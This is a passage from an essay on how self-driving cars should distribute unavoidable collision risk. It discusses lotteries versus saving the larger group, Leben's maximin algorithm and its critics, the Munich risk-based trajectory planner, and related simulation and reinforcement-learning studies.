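| Method | Single person's chance of survival | Chance for each of the five | Expected deaths, 1 against 5 | Expected deaths, 1 against 50 |
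|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted lottery | 17% | 83% | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| Equal-chance lottery | 50% | 50% | 3 | 25.5 |

With one person against n, the weighted lottery results in 2n/(n + 1) expected deaths. This is always below 2, so the lottery adds less than one expected death compared with saving the larger group. A coin toss results in (n + 1)/2 expected deaths, which grows without limit. The weighted lottery adds more deaths when both groups are large. For example, with 50 people against 100, it results in about 67 expected deaths instead of 50.

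Suppose the six people have to choose a method before they know which of them will be alone. Each has an 83% chance of survival if the car saves the larger group, 72% with the weighted lottery and 50% with the coin toss. All six would therefore do best to agree on saving the larger group.

Taurek accepts this kind of agreement for a resource that people share. In his example, a volcano threatens an island, and the captain of the only rescue ship is midway between a crowd in the north and a few people in the south. If the islanders bought the ship together, and none of them knew where they would be during an eruption, they could all have agreed that it should save as many people as possible. The captain then has a duty to sail north, whether or not anyone believes the deaths there would be worse. Public roads resemble the ship more than the privately owned drug, and programmers write a car's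 rules long before any collision. So even on Taurek's principles, it might be right to program cars to save as many people as possible.

The agreement becomes unfair if people know where they are likely to be. Islanders who live in the south would be paying for a ship that usually goes north. Taurek thinks they could insist on an equal share of the benefit, a lower price or compensation elsewhere. Someone who cycles alone to a night shift is in the same position as the southerners, because bus passengers will usually outnumber a lone cyclist. Parfit's remedy is simpler than tossing a coin. He thinks the five should pay David's share of the rescue service. A city could similarly spend more on cycle lanes, which would help the cyclist far more than a coin toss in a rare collision.

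### What a fair chance is worth

With one person on each side, a lottery costs no lives, but it may not achieve anything either. In 1967 the American economist Peter Diamond argued that it does. He was criticising John Harsanyi, who applied the theory of expected utility to whole societies. Let W(A) be the value of saving person A and W(B) the value of saving person B, and suppose the two are equal. The value of a coin toss is then

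½W(A) + ½W(B) = W(A)

So the toss is worth as much as choosing A outright. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a fair chance.

A defender of Harsanyi can answer that having no chance is itself a harm to B, and that W should include this harm, which makes the toss the better option. But someone would have to say how large the harm is, which is difficult if B never learns how the car decided. Diamond's reasoning also doesn't explain why one toss is enough. Once A wins the toss, B again has no chance, so the same reasoning calls for another toss, and a robot that followed it would never stop tossing.

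In 1984 and 1990, the British philosopher John Broome set out a theory of fairness that explains the value of a lottery. In his view, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have equal claims to something indivisible, a lottery gives each of them an equal chance of it as a substitute. Christian Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, quotes Broome's view that fairness is perfect whenever everyone gets the same amount, even if that is "none at all". By this measure, it would be perfectly fair for a car to hit all six people. Broome does not recommend this, because he weighs fairness against the good of saving lives, and with one person against five he thinks saving lives matters more.

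For Broome, then, fairness depends first on the result, and a draw is second best. Other philosophers agree that the result matters but think it is fairer to save the five. If only one person survives, that person has the whole benefit, whereas five survivors share it more evenly. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0.83 with one survivor and 0.17 with five. But the figures swap if we measure harm instead of survival, because when five people survive, one person bears all the harm. A car that chooses whom to hit is distributing harm, so the same argument could justify hitting the five. Parfit's reason for saving them, that fewer people die, is much safer because it doesn't depend on whether we measure harm or survival.

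If the draw itself makes the choice fair, the loser had a real chance, and nobody decided that their life mattered less. Parfit agrees that a coin toss between two individuals gains something and loses nothing. Rob Lawlor goes slightly further in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* and suggests that a toss could be right between a group of 1,000,000 and a group of 1,000,001. On average, the toss would save half a life fewer than always saving the larger group, but it would give the million people in the smaller group an even chance of survival.

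*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) explains that standard cost-benefit analysis gives fair chances no value of their own, so it recommends the better outcome however small the improvement. This matters for robots because their estimates are imprecise. If a car puts the risk to one pedestrian at 30% and to another at 31%, the difference may just be sensor error. Drawing lots would add almost no expected harm, and it would prevent a systematic error in the software from harming the same kind of person every time.

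### Letting numbers count without letting them decide

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to show, without adding up people's losses, that the larger group should be saved. In his theory, a principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it, and people may object only on their own behalf. Scanlon and the American philosopher Frances Kamm start with a rescuer who can save only one of two people and tosses a fair coin to choose. Then a second person joins one side. If the rescuer still tosses the coin, this newcomer can complain that their presence made no difference, although their life matters as much as anyone's. Scanlon and Kamm conclude that the first two people's claims balance each other and the newcomer's claim breaks the tie. Michael Otsuka objects that the newcomer's claim breaks the tie only when combined with the claim of the other person on that side, so the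 argument adds up claims after all.

Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, points out that the complaint also applies to saving the larger group. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person or three, and a second person joins the smaller group. The rescuer still saves the three, so the newcomer makes no difference either. In a weighted lottery, the newcomer would raise the smaller group's chance from one in four to two in five. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, describe such lotteries as a balance between comparative and absolute fairness. Roughly, comparative fairness means treating equal claims alike, and absolute fairness means satisfying as many claims as possible.

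Kamm has discussed lotteries that give each group a chance in proportion to its size. The philosopher Jens Timmermann proposed drawing one individual, with the same chance for everybody, and then saving that person's whole group. The chances are identical, but Adams shows that the two methods can differ if the rescuer finds more people after the draw:

1. John sees one person on the first rock and two on the second. He draws lots with chances of 1/3 and 2/3, the first rock wins, and he swims towards it.
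2. He notices a third person on the second rock. He draws again, with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, and the second rock wins.
3. As he swims there, he notices one more person on each rock, so there are now two people against four.

The chances in the first draw were correct after all, since a third of the people are on the first rock. If only these proportions matter, John should honour the first draw and turn back. But the only change since he set off for the second rock is that he has found one more person on each side. If those two lives matter equally, finding them cannot reverse his duty. Adams concludes that proportional lotteries do not treat everyone with equal respect. Timmermann's method avoids the problem by requiring a new draw in step 3, because the people John has just found had no ticket.

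A robot could easily face such a case, for instance if its camera detects a second pedestrian behind the first. Drawing lots again for each new person might make it dither like Winfield's robot. One remedy is to give each person a random number as soon as the software detects them, and to save the group containing the person with the highest number. When a newcomer appears, the robot changes course only if the newcomer's number is the highest so far and they belong to the group it was not going to save. Everyone then has the same chance of holding the highest number, and the robot rarely has to change course.

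### When a rescue may fail

In the cases so far, the rescuer's choice has determined who lives. On the road, the choice usually only changes people's chances of surviving, since collisions often aren't fatal. Nagler and colleagues cite a 2012 article by the philosopher Katharina Berndt Rasmussen about this complication.

Suppose a boat can either save five people for certain or try to save one person, with a 50% chance of success. Tossing a coin to decide gives each of the five a 50% chance of survival but the single person only 25%. To equalise their chances, the boat must go to the single person two times out of three, which gives everyone a 33% chance. If the attempt to save the single person has only a 2% chance of success, the boat must make it 98% of the time. Everyone's chance of survival then falls to just under 2%, and in more than 96% of cases nobody survives.

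Rasmussen calls this conclusion awkward, because the less likely a rescue is to work, the more often the boat has to attempt it. When the probability is zero, the advice suddenly reverses, and the boat saves the five because it cannot save the single person.

She considers a different method the least problematic. It starts from each person's interest in the best possible chance of survival, and it selects the same option as a rule that maximises the expected number of survivors. Her article, which the 2017 proposal cites, therefore favours the calculation that the proposal was meant to avoid.

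### The motorcyclist's helmet

A rule of minimising deaths can penalise people for taking care. The American philosopher Patrick Lin has discussed a case in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Under this rule, the car will hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive.

Suppose a collision kills 20% of riders with helmets and 60% of riders without. If the car always hits the rider with the helmet, there are 0.2 expected deaths, and the careful rider bears all the risk. A coin toss leaves that rider with a 10% risk of death and the other with 30%, or 0.4 expected deaths. The toss equalises their chances of being hit but not their chances of survival. To equalise their chances of survival, the car would have to hit the rider with the helmet three times out of four. Each would then face a 15% risk of death, and there would be 0.3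 expected deaths. An equal-opportunity rule therefore has to specify whether it equalises the chance of being hit or the chance of survival.

*In Defence of Pigou–Dalton for Chances* (Stefánsson, 2023) argues that when two people are alike in every other morally relevant way, it is better to raise the survival chance of the one more likely to die. Under the coin toss, the rider without a helmet is more likely to die, so the principle seems to favour shifting some of the risk to the other rider. But the riders may not be alike in every other relevant way, because one took a precaution. Many theorists of equal opportunity accept inequalities that result from people's choices but object to those that result from their circumstances. They could accept the coin toss's 10% and 30% risks of death, unless the rider without a helmet was too poor to buy one.

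The helmet is also a good test of the incentive argument. Nagler and Helbing hold that favouring any group would "undermine incentives to minimize risks for everyone". The table shows the risk of death in a dilemma of this kind for a rider who considers only such dilemmas when deciding whether to wear a helmet. It is assumed that a car that minimises deaths tosses a coin when both riders have made the same choice.

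| Car's rule | Rider's choice | Risk if the other rider has a helmet | Risk if the other rider has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | Helmet | 10% | 20% |
| Minimise deaths | No helmet | 0% | 30% |
| Toss a coin | Helmet | 10% | 10% |
| Toss a coin | No helmet | 30% | 30% |

A helmet always helps the rider if cars toss a coin to decide whom to hit. If cars minimise deaths instead, it helps only when the other rider has no helmet, so this rider would be safer without one once more than half of all riders wear helmets. In this example, the incentive to wear a helmet changes in the direction that Nagler and Helbing predict.

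The effect is tiny, however. Suppose a rider has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an ordinary crash and a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a dilemma. Wearing a helmet lowers the yearly risk of death in ordinary crashes by 4 in 1,000, while going without one lowers the risk in dilemmas by at most 1 in a million, so a sensible rider would still wear it. A trajectory planner that passed a little closer to riders with helmets on every trip could affect them far more. When dilemmas are rare, the careful rider's main complaint is unfairness.

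A helmet also protects only its wearer, whereas the incentive argument concerns measures that protect everyone. Suppose a town of 100,000 people could prevent one death by building a safer crossing for €1 million. Each resident would pay €10 and lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000. No resident would build the crossing alone, even if all faced the same risk, so the town has to decide together. If every car spared a favoured tenth of the residents in a dilemma, those residents would have slightly less reason to vote for the crossing. They would still have some reason, because most collisions involve no choice between victims, and they could block the crossing only if they controlled the council. The incentive argument is therefore most plausible when the favoured people are also in power, such as officials with high scores under a Citizen Score.

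This is a poor argument against saving the larger group. Five people who happen to be standing together are not a lasting elite, and any of them might be the one alone next time. People who usually travel alone are an exception, but the reason to protect them is again fairness, not incentives.

### People who were in no danger

All six of Taurek's strangers needed the drug, but a car can endanger someone who was safe. Suppose it cannot stop before hitting a pedestrian in its lane but could swerve onto the pavement, where a woman is waiting for a bus. A coin toss would move half the risk from the pedestrian to her without reducing the expected number of deaths. It is unclear whether a rule that covers "everyone at risk" includes her, because she is at risk only if the car treats the pavement as an option.

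Taurek's argument does not support including the woman on the pavement in the lottery. If David owns the drug, the five may not take it from him, and Taurek says they would be murderers if they did. The woman is like David in that case, since she already has what she needs to survive. The passengers' position is weaker, because they chose the trip and benefit from it.

Walden, in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, adds that who ends up in which position can itself count as a lottery, held before anyone tosses a coin. Whatever makes a coin toss fair is equally a reason to accept that first lottery. Walden uses this point to weaken a main argument against saving the larger group. The same point also weakens the case for a toss between the pedestrian and the woman, because luck has already put one of them in the car's path. Parfit similarly writes that coin tosses can only transfer natural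 injustice, not remove it.

Where people stand is not always a matter of luck, though. Someone who lives on a road without a pavement is in the path of cars every day, so the first lottery is biased against them. Building a pavement would correct this, but a coin toss in a rare dilemma hardly would. Including bystanders in the draw would also make pavements less safe, which would penalise caution just as hitting the rider with the helmet would.

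The case is harder with five people in the lane and one on the pavement. If none of the six knew where they would be standing, each would have a 5 in 6 chance of dying if the car stayed in its lane and a 1 in 6 chance if it swerved. The agreement that favoured saving the larger group would now favour swerving onto the pavement. Anyone who rejects this must hold that a bystander's right to safety can outweigh four additional deaths, and must then say how many additional deaths would outweigh that right.

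A lottery is easiest to defend where none of these problems arises. Suppose a car is skidding towards two pedestrians who are standing close together, and it can steer to miss either one but not both. Both are already in danger, and a collision would harm them about equally. Drawing lots would cause no extra deaths and would not endanger anyone who was safe.

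## Sharing risk instead of drawing lots

A car usually has to choose between paths that give the people nearby different chances of being hurt, and seldom between one certain death and another. Broome treats a lottery as a substitute for dividing something indivisible, but risk can often be divided. A car's software can compare paths by how they spread the risk and pick one without drawing lots. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several rules for this, and engineers have tested some of them in simulators.

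Suppose a car can no longer avoid endangering two pedestrians, A and B. It can take a path to the left, in the centre or to the right, with these risks of death:

| Choice | A | B | Expected deaths | Higher risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 25% | 2% | 0.27 | 25% | 23 points |
| Centre | 20% | 18% | 0.38 | 20% | 2 points |
| Right | 24% | 24% | 0.48 | 24% | none |
| Random draw among the three | 23% | 15% | 0.38 | 23% | 8 points |

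A rule that minimises total risk picks the left path. Maximin, which chooses the option whose worst-off person fares best, picks the centre path. Strict equality picks the right path, even though both A and B would be safer in the centre. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is the standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

The choice between left and centre is harder. Going left instead of staying in the centre raises A's risk by 5 points and lowers B's by 16. Someone who adds up risks prefers left because the total falls. A supporter of maximin objects that going left makes B safer by increasing the risk to A, who is already in more danger.

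The random draw gives each path the same chance, but A and B still have different chances of survival because no path favours A. It also sometimes picks the right-hand path, which is worse for both of them than the centre. A draw between only the left and centre paths would be better for both than the three-way draw, with a 22.5% risk of death for A and 10% for B. Any lottery between paths should first exclude those that are worse for everyone than another path.

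### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

The American philosopher Derek Leben proposed maximin for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), as an alternative to minimising total harm. The algorithm works like this:

1. For each action open to the car, estimate every person's probability of survival.
2. Find the lowest probability under each action.
3. Choose the action for which this lowest probability is highest.
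4. If two actions tie, compare the next-lowest probabilities, and so on.

In the example, the lowest probabilities of survival are 75% on the left, 80% in the centre and 76% on the right, so the car stays in the centre. Leben calls the repeated comparison in step 4 leximin. Leximin can also account for injuries. *On Rawlsian Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Feldhaus, 2026) explains that if two actions carry the same risk of death but one would also leave a second person disabled for life, the car should choose the other.

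The argument for the algorithm comes from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of their society from an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance about who they will turn out to be. Leben asks which action a self-interested person would accept if they might be anyone involved in the collision and, like Rawls, assumes they would choose by maximin. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) called the idea "eminently feasible" and contrasted it with a "Randian algorithm" that would put the driver's interests first.

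In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) also argues that morality evolved to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that maximin is the most effective solution. He concludes that engineers should work on that problem directly, because a machine that learned from human judgements would also learn human prejudices. Feldhaus objects that morality may no longer serve only the purpose it evolved for, since it now protects animals and people who cannot cooperate. He also notes that Leben defends the theory by its fit with everyday intuitions but does not explain which intuitions count as evidence and which are prejudices.

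The algorithm works well when deaths are certain. If a car must kill either one person or five, the lowest probability of survival is zero either way. The next-lowest is 100% if the one person dies and zero if the five die, so the car spares the five. Repeated maximin saves the larger group without adding up people's losses.

When deaths are uncertain, maximin can disregard the number of people at risk. Suppose one path exposes one person to a 51% risk of death, and another exposes five people to a 50% risk each. Under maximin, the car takes the path towards the five, because the worst-off person there is slightly safer. That path leads to 2.5 expected deaths instead of 0.51. If the single person's risk were also 50%, the worst-off people would tie and the car would spare the five. An error of one percentage point in the car's estimate could therefore add about two expected deaths.

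The maximin algorithm also treats careful people no better than a rule that minimises deaths does. It always sends the car into the motorcyclist who is wearing a helmet rather than the one who isn't.

### Keeling's objections

Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, accepts that some cars will have to decide how to divide an unavoidable risk, but rejects Leben's answer. In two of his objections, he questions whether Leben can appeal to Rawls at all.

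Rawls described four stages. People first choose principles of justice behind the veil, then a constitution, and then ordinary laws. In the last stage, judges and officials apply those laws to particular cases. The veil lifts a little at each stage, and by the last one everybody has all the facts. Keeling places collisions at the last stage, where the veil has no role. Feldhaus agrees, and thinks Leben confuses choosing principles with applying them.

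This objection is less damaging than it looks. The car applies its rule to a particular collision, but the programmer wrote the rule long before, without knowing who would be involved. Writing the rule is therefore more like passing a law than judging a case. The objection still has some force, because a Rawlsian legislator would start from Rawls's principles of liberty and equality, which don't cover applying maximin to chances of survival.

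Keeling also points out that Rawls recommended maximin only under special conditions, which Keeling thinks a collision does not meet. One condition was that the people choosing have little or no idea how likely each outcome is, but Leben's algorithm starts from a full table of probabilities. Someone who had that table and assumed an equal chance of being any of the people involved would do best by minimising total risk. The six people in the earlier example agreed to save the larger group by the same reasoning.

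Keeling also objects to the results of repeated maximin. He argues that it can select outcomes to which a passenger could not rationally consent, and that it gives "undue weight" to the worst-off. If one action kills a passenger and the other leaves pedestrians with lifelong injuries, the algorithm saves the passenger, no matter how many pedestrians are injured.

According to Feldhaus, Leben replies that such a case is very improbable, and that he would rather be one of the injured pedestrians than the passenger who dies. Feldhaus answers that not everyone would. Some people who suffer severely refuse treatment or seek help to die, and an Olympic athlete might not choose life at any cost. He suggests that Leben could instead use Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. If almost everyone would let one person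 die to spare a hundred people lifelong injury, the rule would have to change.

Leben's point about improbability helps only if the case requires a certain death on one side and certain injuries on the other. The same problem arises when comparing a 51% risk to one person with a 50% risk to five, or any slightly higher risk to one person with slightly lower risks to many. A busy car might make such comparisons on every trip, though with much smaller risks. Keeling says that he and Leben agree more than they disagree, and he proposes a different algorithm rather than giving up on the project.

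### The Munich planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine several principles instead of choosing one. They work at the Technical University of Munich and have published their code. In an earlier paper, Geisslinger and others had argued for an "ethics of risk" and turned three principles into equations: minimise total risk, treat people equally, and give priority to the worst-off. The planner adds responsibility and a cap on acceptable risk, and follows these steps:

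1. Generate many possible paths from the car's present position.
2. Estimate the risk of each path to each road user.
3. Sort the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds the cap on risk falls below the top level.
4. Within the highest level that contains any path, calculate a cost for each path and take the cheapest.
5. Repeat at the next time step.

To estimate risk, the planner first uses a neural network to predict where everybody else is likely to be, which gives the probability of a collision. For the harm, it calculates how abruptly a collision would change each person's speed. For person A in a collision with B, this change is

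Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the collision angle. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. The formula thus shows why the same collision is so much worse for the person on foot.

A second formula converts the change in speed and the point of impact into a harm score between 0 and 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted it to American crash records, measuring harm as the probability of a serious injury. They made separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They left out age, gender, quality of life and property damage. They also declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, whereas Leben's algorithm always ranks death as worse.

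The cap on risk has to be above zero, because a planner that allowed no risk would never set off. In an example from Geisslinger and colleagues, a car stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the cap and staying behind would not. The car may exceed the cap only when every path does, and then the planner considers only risk, ignoring comfort and travel time. The cap serves the purpose of the prevention rule, since it applies on every ordinary trip and expresses "all reasonable efforts" as a number. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the number open and suggest that the safety of human drivers could be a first indication.

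Four terms determine the cost of risk. R_i is the risk to person i, H_i is the harm they would suffer, and n is the number of road users.

| Term | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk (J_B) | sum of all R_i, divided by n | a low average risk |
| Equality (J_E) | average gap between R_i and R_j over all pairs | similar risks for everyone |
| Worst-off (J_M) | (highest H_i) to the power γ | a less severe worst injury |
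| Responsibility (J_R) | sum of r_i R_i | less weight for people who caused the danger |

The total is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where each w is a weight. In ordinary driving, the planner adds costs for comfort and progress.

Unlike Leben's maximin, the worst-off term ignores probability. For example, one path might have a 0.1% chance of hitting a pedestrian hard (harm 0.9), and another a 20% chance of hitting the same pedestrian less hard (harm 0.5). The risks are 0.0009 and 0.1, so the first path is over a hundred times safer. But with equal weights and γ = 1, the total-risk and worst-off terms add up to 0.90 for the safer path and 0.60 for the other, so the planner chooses the more dangerous path unless the cap has already excluded it. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced γ because the worst-off term neglects probabilities that are usually low. A larger γ shrinks the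 term, but in this example γ must be at least 22 for the planner to choose the safer path.

Dividing by n also has the side effect of making the same risk to one person count for less against comfort and progress when more road users are nearby. A person at a risk of 0.2 adds 0.1 to the total-risk term if there are two road users, but only a tenth as much, 0.01, if there are twenty.

### Should responsibility count?

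The responsibility term reduces the weight of a person's risk by a share r, which is always below 1 so that everyone's safety still counts. Geisslinger and colleagues give three grounds for a reduction. The first is breaking a traffic rule. The second is that motor vehicles bring more danger to the road than people on foot, so they carry a small share regardless of how they are driven. The third is having had more opportunity than the other party to avoid the collision, like a driver who runs into the car in front.

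The planner detects a broken rule by calculating the area each person could physically reach without breaking the law. If a collision happens outside that area but somewhere the person could physically reach, they broke a rule.

Geisslinger and colleagues hope that this term will discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road in the knowledge that the car will stop. The term fits badly with the equal-opportunity rule, under which everyone at risk counts the same. The planner also cannot tell whether the person stepping out is a small child or someone running from an attacker. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and leave the size of r for later research.

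Another problem with the formula in Geisslinger and colleagues' preprint is that it divides the total-risk term by the number of road users but not the responsibility term. With six road users and r = 0.5, the first term adds a sixth of a rule-breaker's risk to the cost, and the second subtracts half of it. Endangering that person therefore lowers the combined cost from these two terms. This is presumably a slip, since they write that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. Dividing both terms by the number of road users would fix it.

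### What the Munich simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from a public collection, covering city streets, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were written to be dangerous. The researchers compared their planner, with all the weights equal, with a selfish planner that counted only the car's own risk and a standard planner that did not count risk.

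Since most risks were close to zero, the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everybody. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one kept the car's own risk about as low and made the risk to people outside the car much lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants, because a collision harms them more.

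The collisions in the simulation gave a less clear result. For at least some people outside the car, total harm was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and to the small number of accidents.

The test left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. No pedestrian in the simulation could learn to take advantage of a cautious car or be discouraged from doing so. The test therefore supports counting other people's risk, but it provides no evidence about whether responsibility should count.

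### Principles that oppose each other

The lawyer Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo replied to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles may directly oppose each other. The worst-off term seems a fair example of the first complaint. Rawls wanted to improve the prospects of the least advantaged members of society, whereas the term compares the severity of possible injuries without regard to their probability.

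The choice between left, centre and right illustrates the second. Suppose any collision would be fatal, so that harm is 1 on every path and the worst-off term cannot distinguish them. Leaving out responsibility, the other two terms are:

| Path | Total-risk term | Equality term | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.135 | 0.23 | 0.365 |
| Centre | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Right | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

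The left path has the lowest total risk, and the right path spreads risk most equally. If total risk and equality have equal weight, the planner stays in the centre, which is best on neither measure. It goes left if total risk has more than 3.8 times the weight of equality, and right if equality has more than 2.5 times the weight of total risk. Both people are worse off on the right path than in the centre.

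Conflict between principles is not in itself a fault, since the reason for using several is that none seems right alone. A weighted sum also handles some cases better than maximin. If the car must choose between a 51% risk to one person and a 50% risk to each of five, the Munich terms with equal weights clearly favour endangering the one. But the weights determine whom the car endangers, and Geisslinger and colleagues use equal weights only as an example, without saying what the weights should be.

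Setting the weights is therefore a moral decision. Geisslinger and colleagues want the weights to come from a social consensus, but also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals may want different ones. Letting individuals choose would be hard to reconcile with the equal-opportunity rule, because a pedestrian's risk would then depend on whose car was approaching. The researchers also cite evidence that passengers have an incentive to prefer cars that protect them above all else. Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book about regulating such choices, and Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, quotes its conclusion that "we the people have to decide who to save".

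A simple safeguard against levelling down would be to discard any path that is worse for everyone than some other path, before calculating any costs. This removes the right-hand path whatever the weights are. It would not settle the choice between left and centre, though, and on a crowded road few paths are better for everyone.

### Risk from another person's point of view

A manoeuvre that looks safe from inside a car can look dangerous from the next lane. Tolksdorf and colleagues give the example of an automated car that overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then cuts in. The automated car's sensors may have tracked the slower vehicle throughout, but that vehicle's driver may not know the automated car is there.

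They therefore calculate two risks for each pair of road users. One is the risk to the automated car, given the information it has about the other vehicle. The other is the risk to the other road user, given what that person can probably predict about the car. An egoistic planner minimises only the risk to the car itself, an altruistic planner only the risk to others, and a collective planner the average of the two. All three also try to keep the car on its route and at its intended speed.

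The Munich harm formula gives a pedestrian and a car very different results for the same collision, so Tolksdorf and colleagues overstate their case when they say that the Munich planner accounts for none of these differences between road users. Their method does add an estimate of how predictable the car is to others. Software that makes such estimates barely exists yet, so the researchers set the level of uncertainty by hand as low, moderate or high.

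They used 683 scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 where lanes merge, and 65 recorded on an American motorway. They simulated each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the other two, at different levels of uncertainty. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%.

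These percentages have different baselines. If the car's own risk were three times that of one other driver, an 8% increase for the car would outweigh a 22% decrease for that driver. But Tolksdorf and colleagues also measured combined risk, and the collective planner did at least as well as the egoistic one. The altruistic planner did worst overall. It exposed the car to much more risk, often with little extra benefit to anyone else, which suggests that a car should not simply sacrifice its passengers.

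In one simulated scenario at the T-junction, the egoistic planner turned left before another car reached the junction, while the collective and altruistic planners stopped to let it pass. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers could predict its movements well. Otherwise, it slowed down and took a wider gap behind the second car. Considering others slowed the car very little. At the T-junction, it covered an average of 52.3 metres with the egoistic planner and between 51.7 and 52.0 metres with the collective one.

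The other vehicles again followed fixed courses and could not brake for the automated car. The risk figures are the planners' own estimates, so a planner built to minimise a measure was also judged by that measure. The test compared this planner with an egoistic one rather than the Munich one, so it can't show whether this planner or the Munich planner shares risk better.

The collective planner minimises the total risk to the car and everybody it might hit, with no term for equality or for the worst-off person. In the example with A and B, it would go left and leave A with nearly all the danger. Its results show that counting the risk to other people at all makes them safer, but it has no way to divide the remaining risk fairly among them.

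### Learning to keep risk low

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a system by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Their system, EthicAR, gains points for making progress, keeping to the desired speed and arriving. It loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also has a separate budget for risk:

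maximise the expected reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ η

Risk is again R = P × H, where P is the probability of a collision and H is the harm given by the Munich formula. The cost in the "ethical" version combines the Munich terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off, while the cost in the "selfish" version includes only the risk to the car itself. During training, the penalty for cost rises whenever the cost exceeds the limit η.

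Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so software that learns by sampling its past experience evenly seldom revisits them. Li and Okhrin made their software revisit the moments it could learn the most from, including risky ones. They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes Waymo recorded in six American cities and tested it on 75 others. A standard version had the same rewards but no penalty for risk.

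| Version | Cost limit η | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

At the strict limit of 0.6, the ethical version lowered the risk to others from 0.398 to 0.071. The selfish version, which limits only the car's own risk, lowered it to 0.099, about nine tenths of the same improvement, because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also avoids hitting other people. The remaining difference of 0.028 is small compared with the variation in the results, which is about 0.07 for both versions.

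Li and Okhrin conclude that consideration for others also protects the car. This was true at the limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but at 1.0 the selfish version was slightly safer for its own passengers. When trained without the extra practice on informative moments, the ethical version put others at slightly more risk than the selfish one at the strictest limit (0.165 against 0.154). So an engineer cannot assume that software will follow an ethical principle just because it is in the cost function.

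One test scene resembles the Munich example of the cyclist. On a narrow two-way road with a queue of oncoming cars, the standard version of the software squeezed past a cyclist. The ethical version stayed behind the cyclist, and its risk to others remained at about 0.1 until near the end. The software had learned to avoid this dangerous position without a specific rule against overtaking.

The budget is weaker than the Munich cap because it limits the expected risk over a whole drive rather than the risk of each path. A car that drives very carefully most of the time could stay within the budget while occasionally exposing one person to great danger. Li and Okhrin calculated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from their recorded movements, with some random error added. A car on a real street would have to predict those movements, so its risk estimates would probably be less accurate.

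### Where a draw still helps

None of these rules settles the earlier case of the skidding car and two pedestrians equally at risk. If hitting either one carries a 30% risk of death, both options produce the same pair of risks, 30% and zero. They therefore have the same total risk, the same gap and the same worst-off position, and repeated maximin ties too. Maximin can't produce a unique decision here, although Leben writes that it can in even the most difficult dilemmas. A random draw could break the tie.

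Drawing lots can also give everybody a lower risk than risk-sharing rules do. Suppose the left path carries a 60% risk of death for A and none for B, the right path reverses these risks, and the centre path carries a 50% risk for each. Under maximin or strict equality, the robot would take the centre path, with one expected death. The Munich terms give the same result if they are weighted equally. A coin toss between left and right would give each person a 30% risk before the toss and reduce the expected deaths to 0.6.

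The rules leave this out because they compare only single paths. A planner could also compare draws between paths, but someone would have to decide that fairness depends on each person's risk before the draw. After the draw, one person faces a 60% risk, and maximin would again select the centre. The car, like Winfield's robot, would therefore have to store its choice and keep to it.

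## What laws require and what the public prefers

Geisslinger and colleagues wanted a social consensus to set the weights in their planner, and the obvious places to look for one are laws and opinion polls. German and EU law forbid cars from favouring people by age or sex, and most official texts contain some form of the prevention rule. But no German or EU text requires a car to draw lots, and none settles whether it may consider how many people it would hit.

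### The German ethics commission

In June 2017, a German government commission published twenty ethical rules for automated driving. Its chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court.

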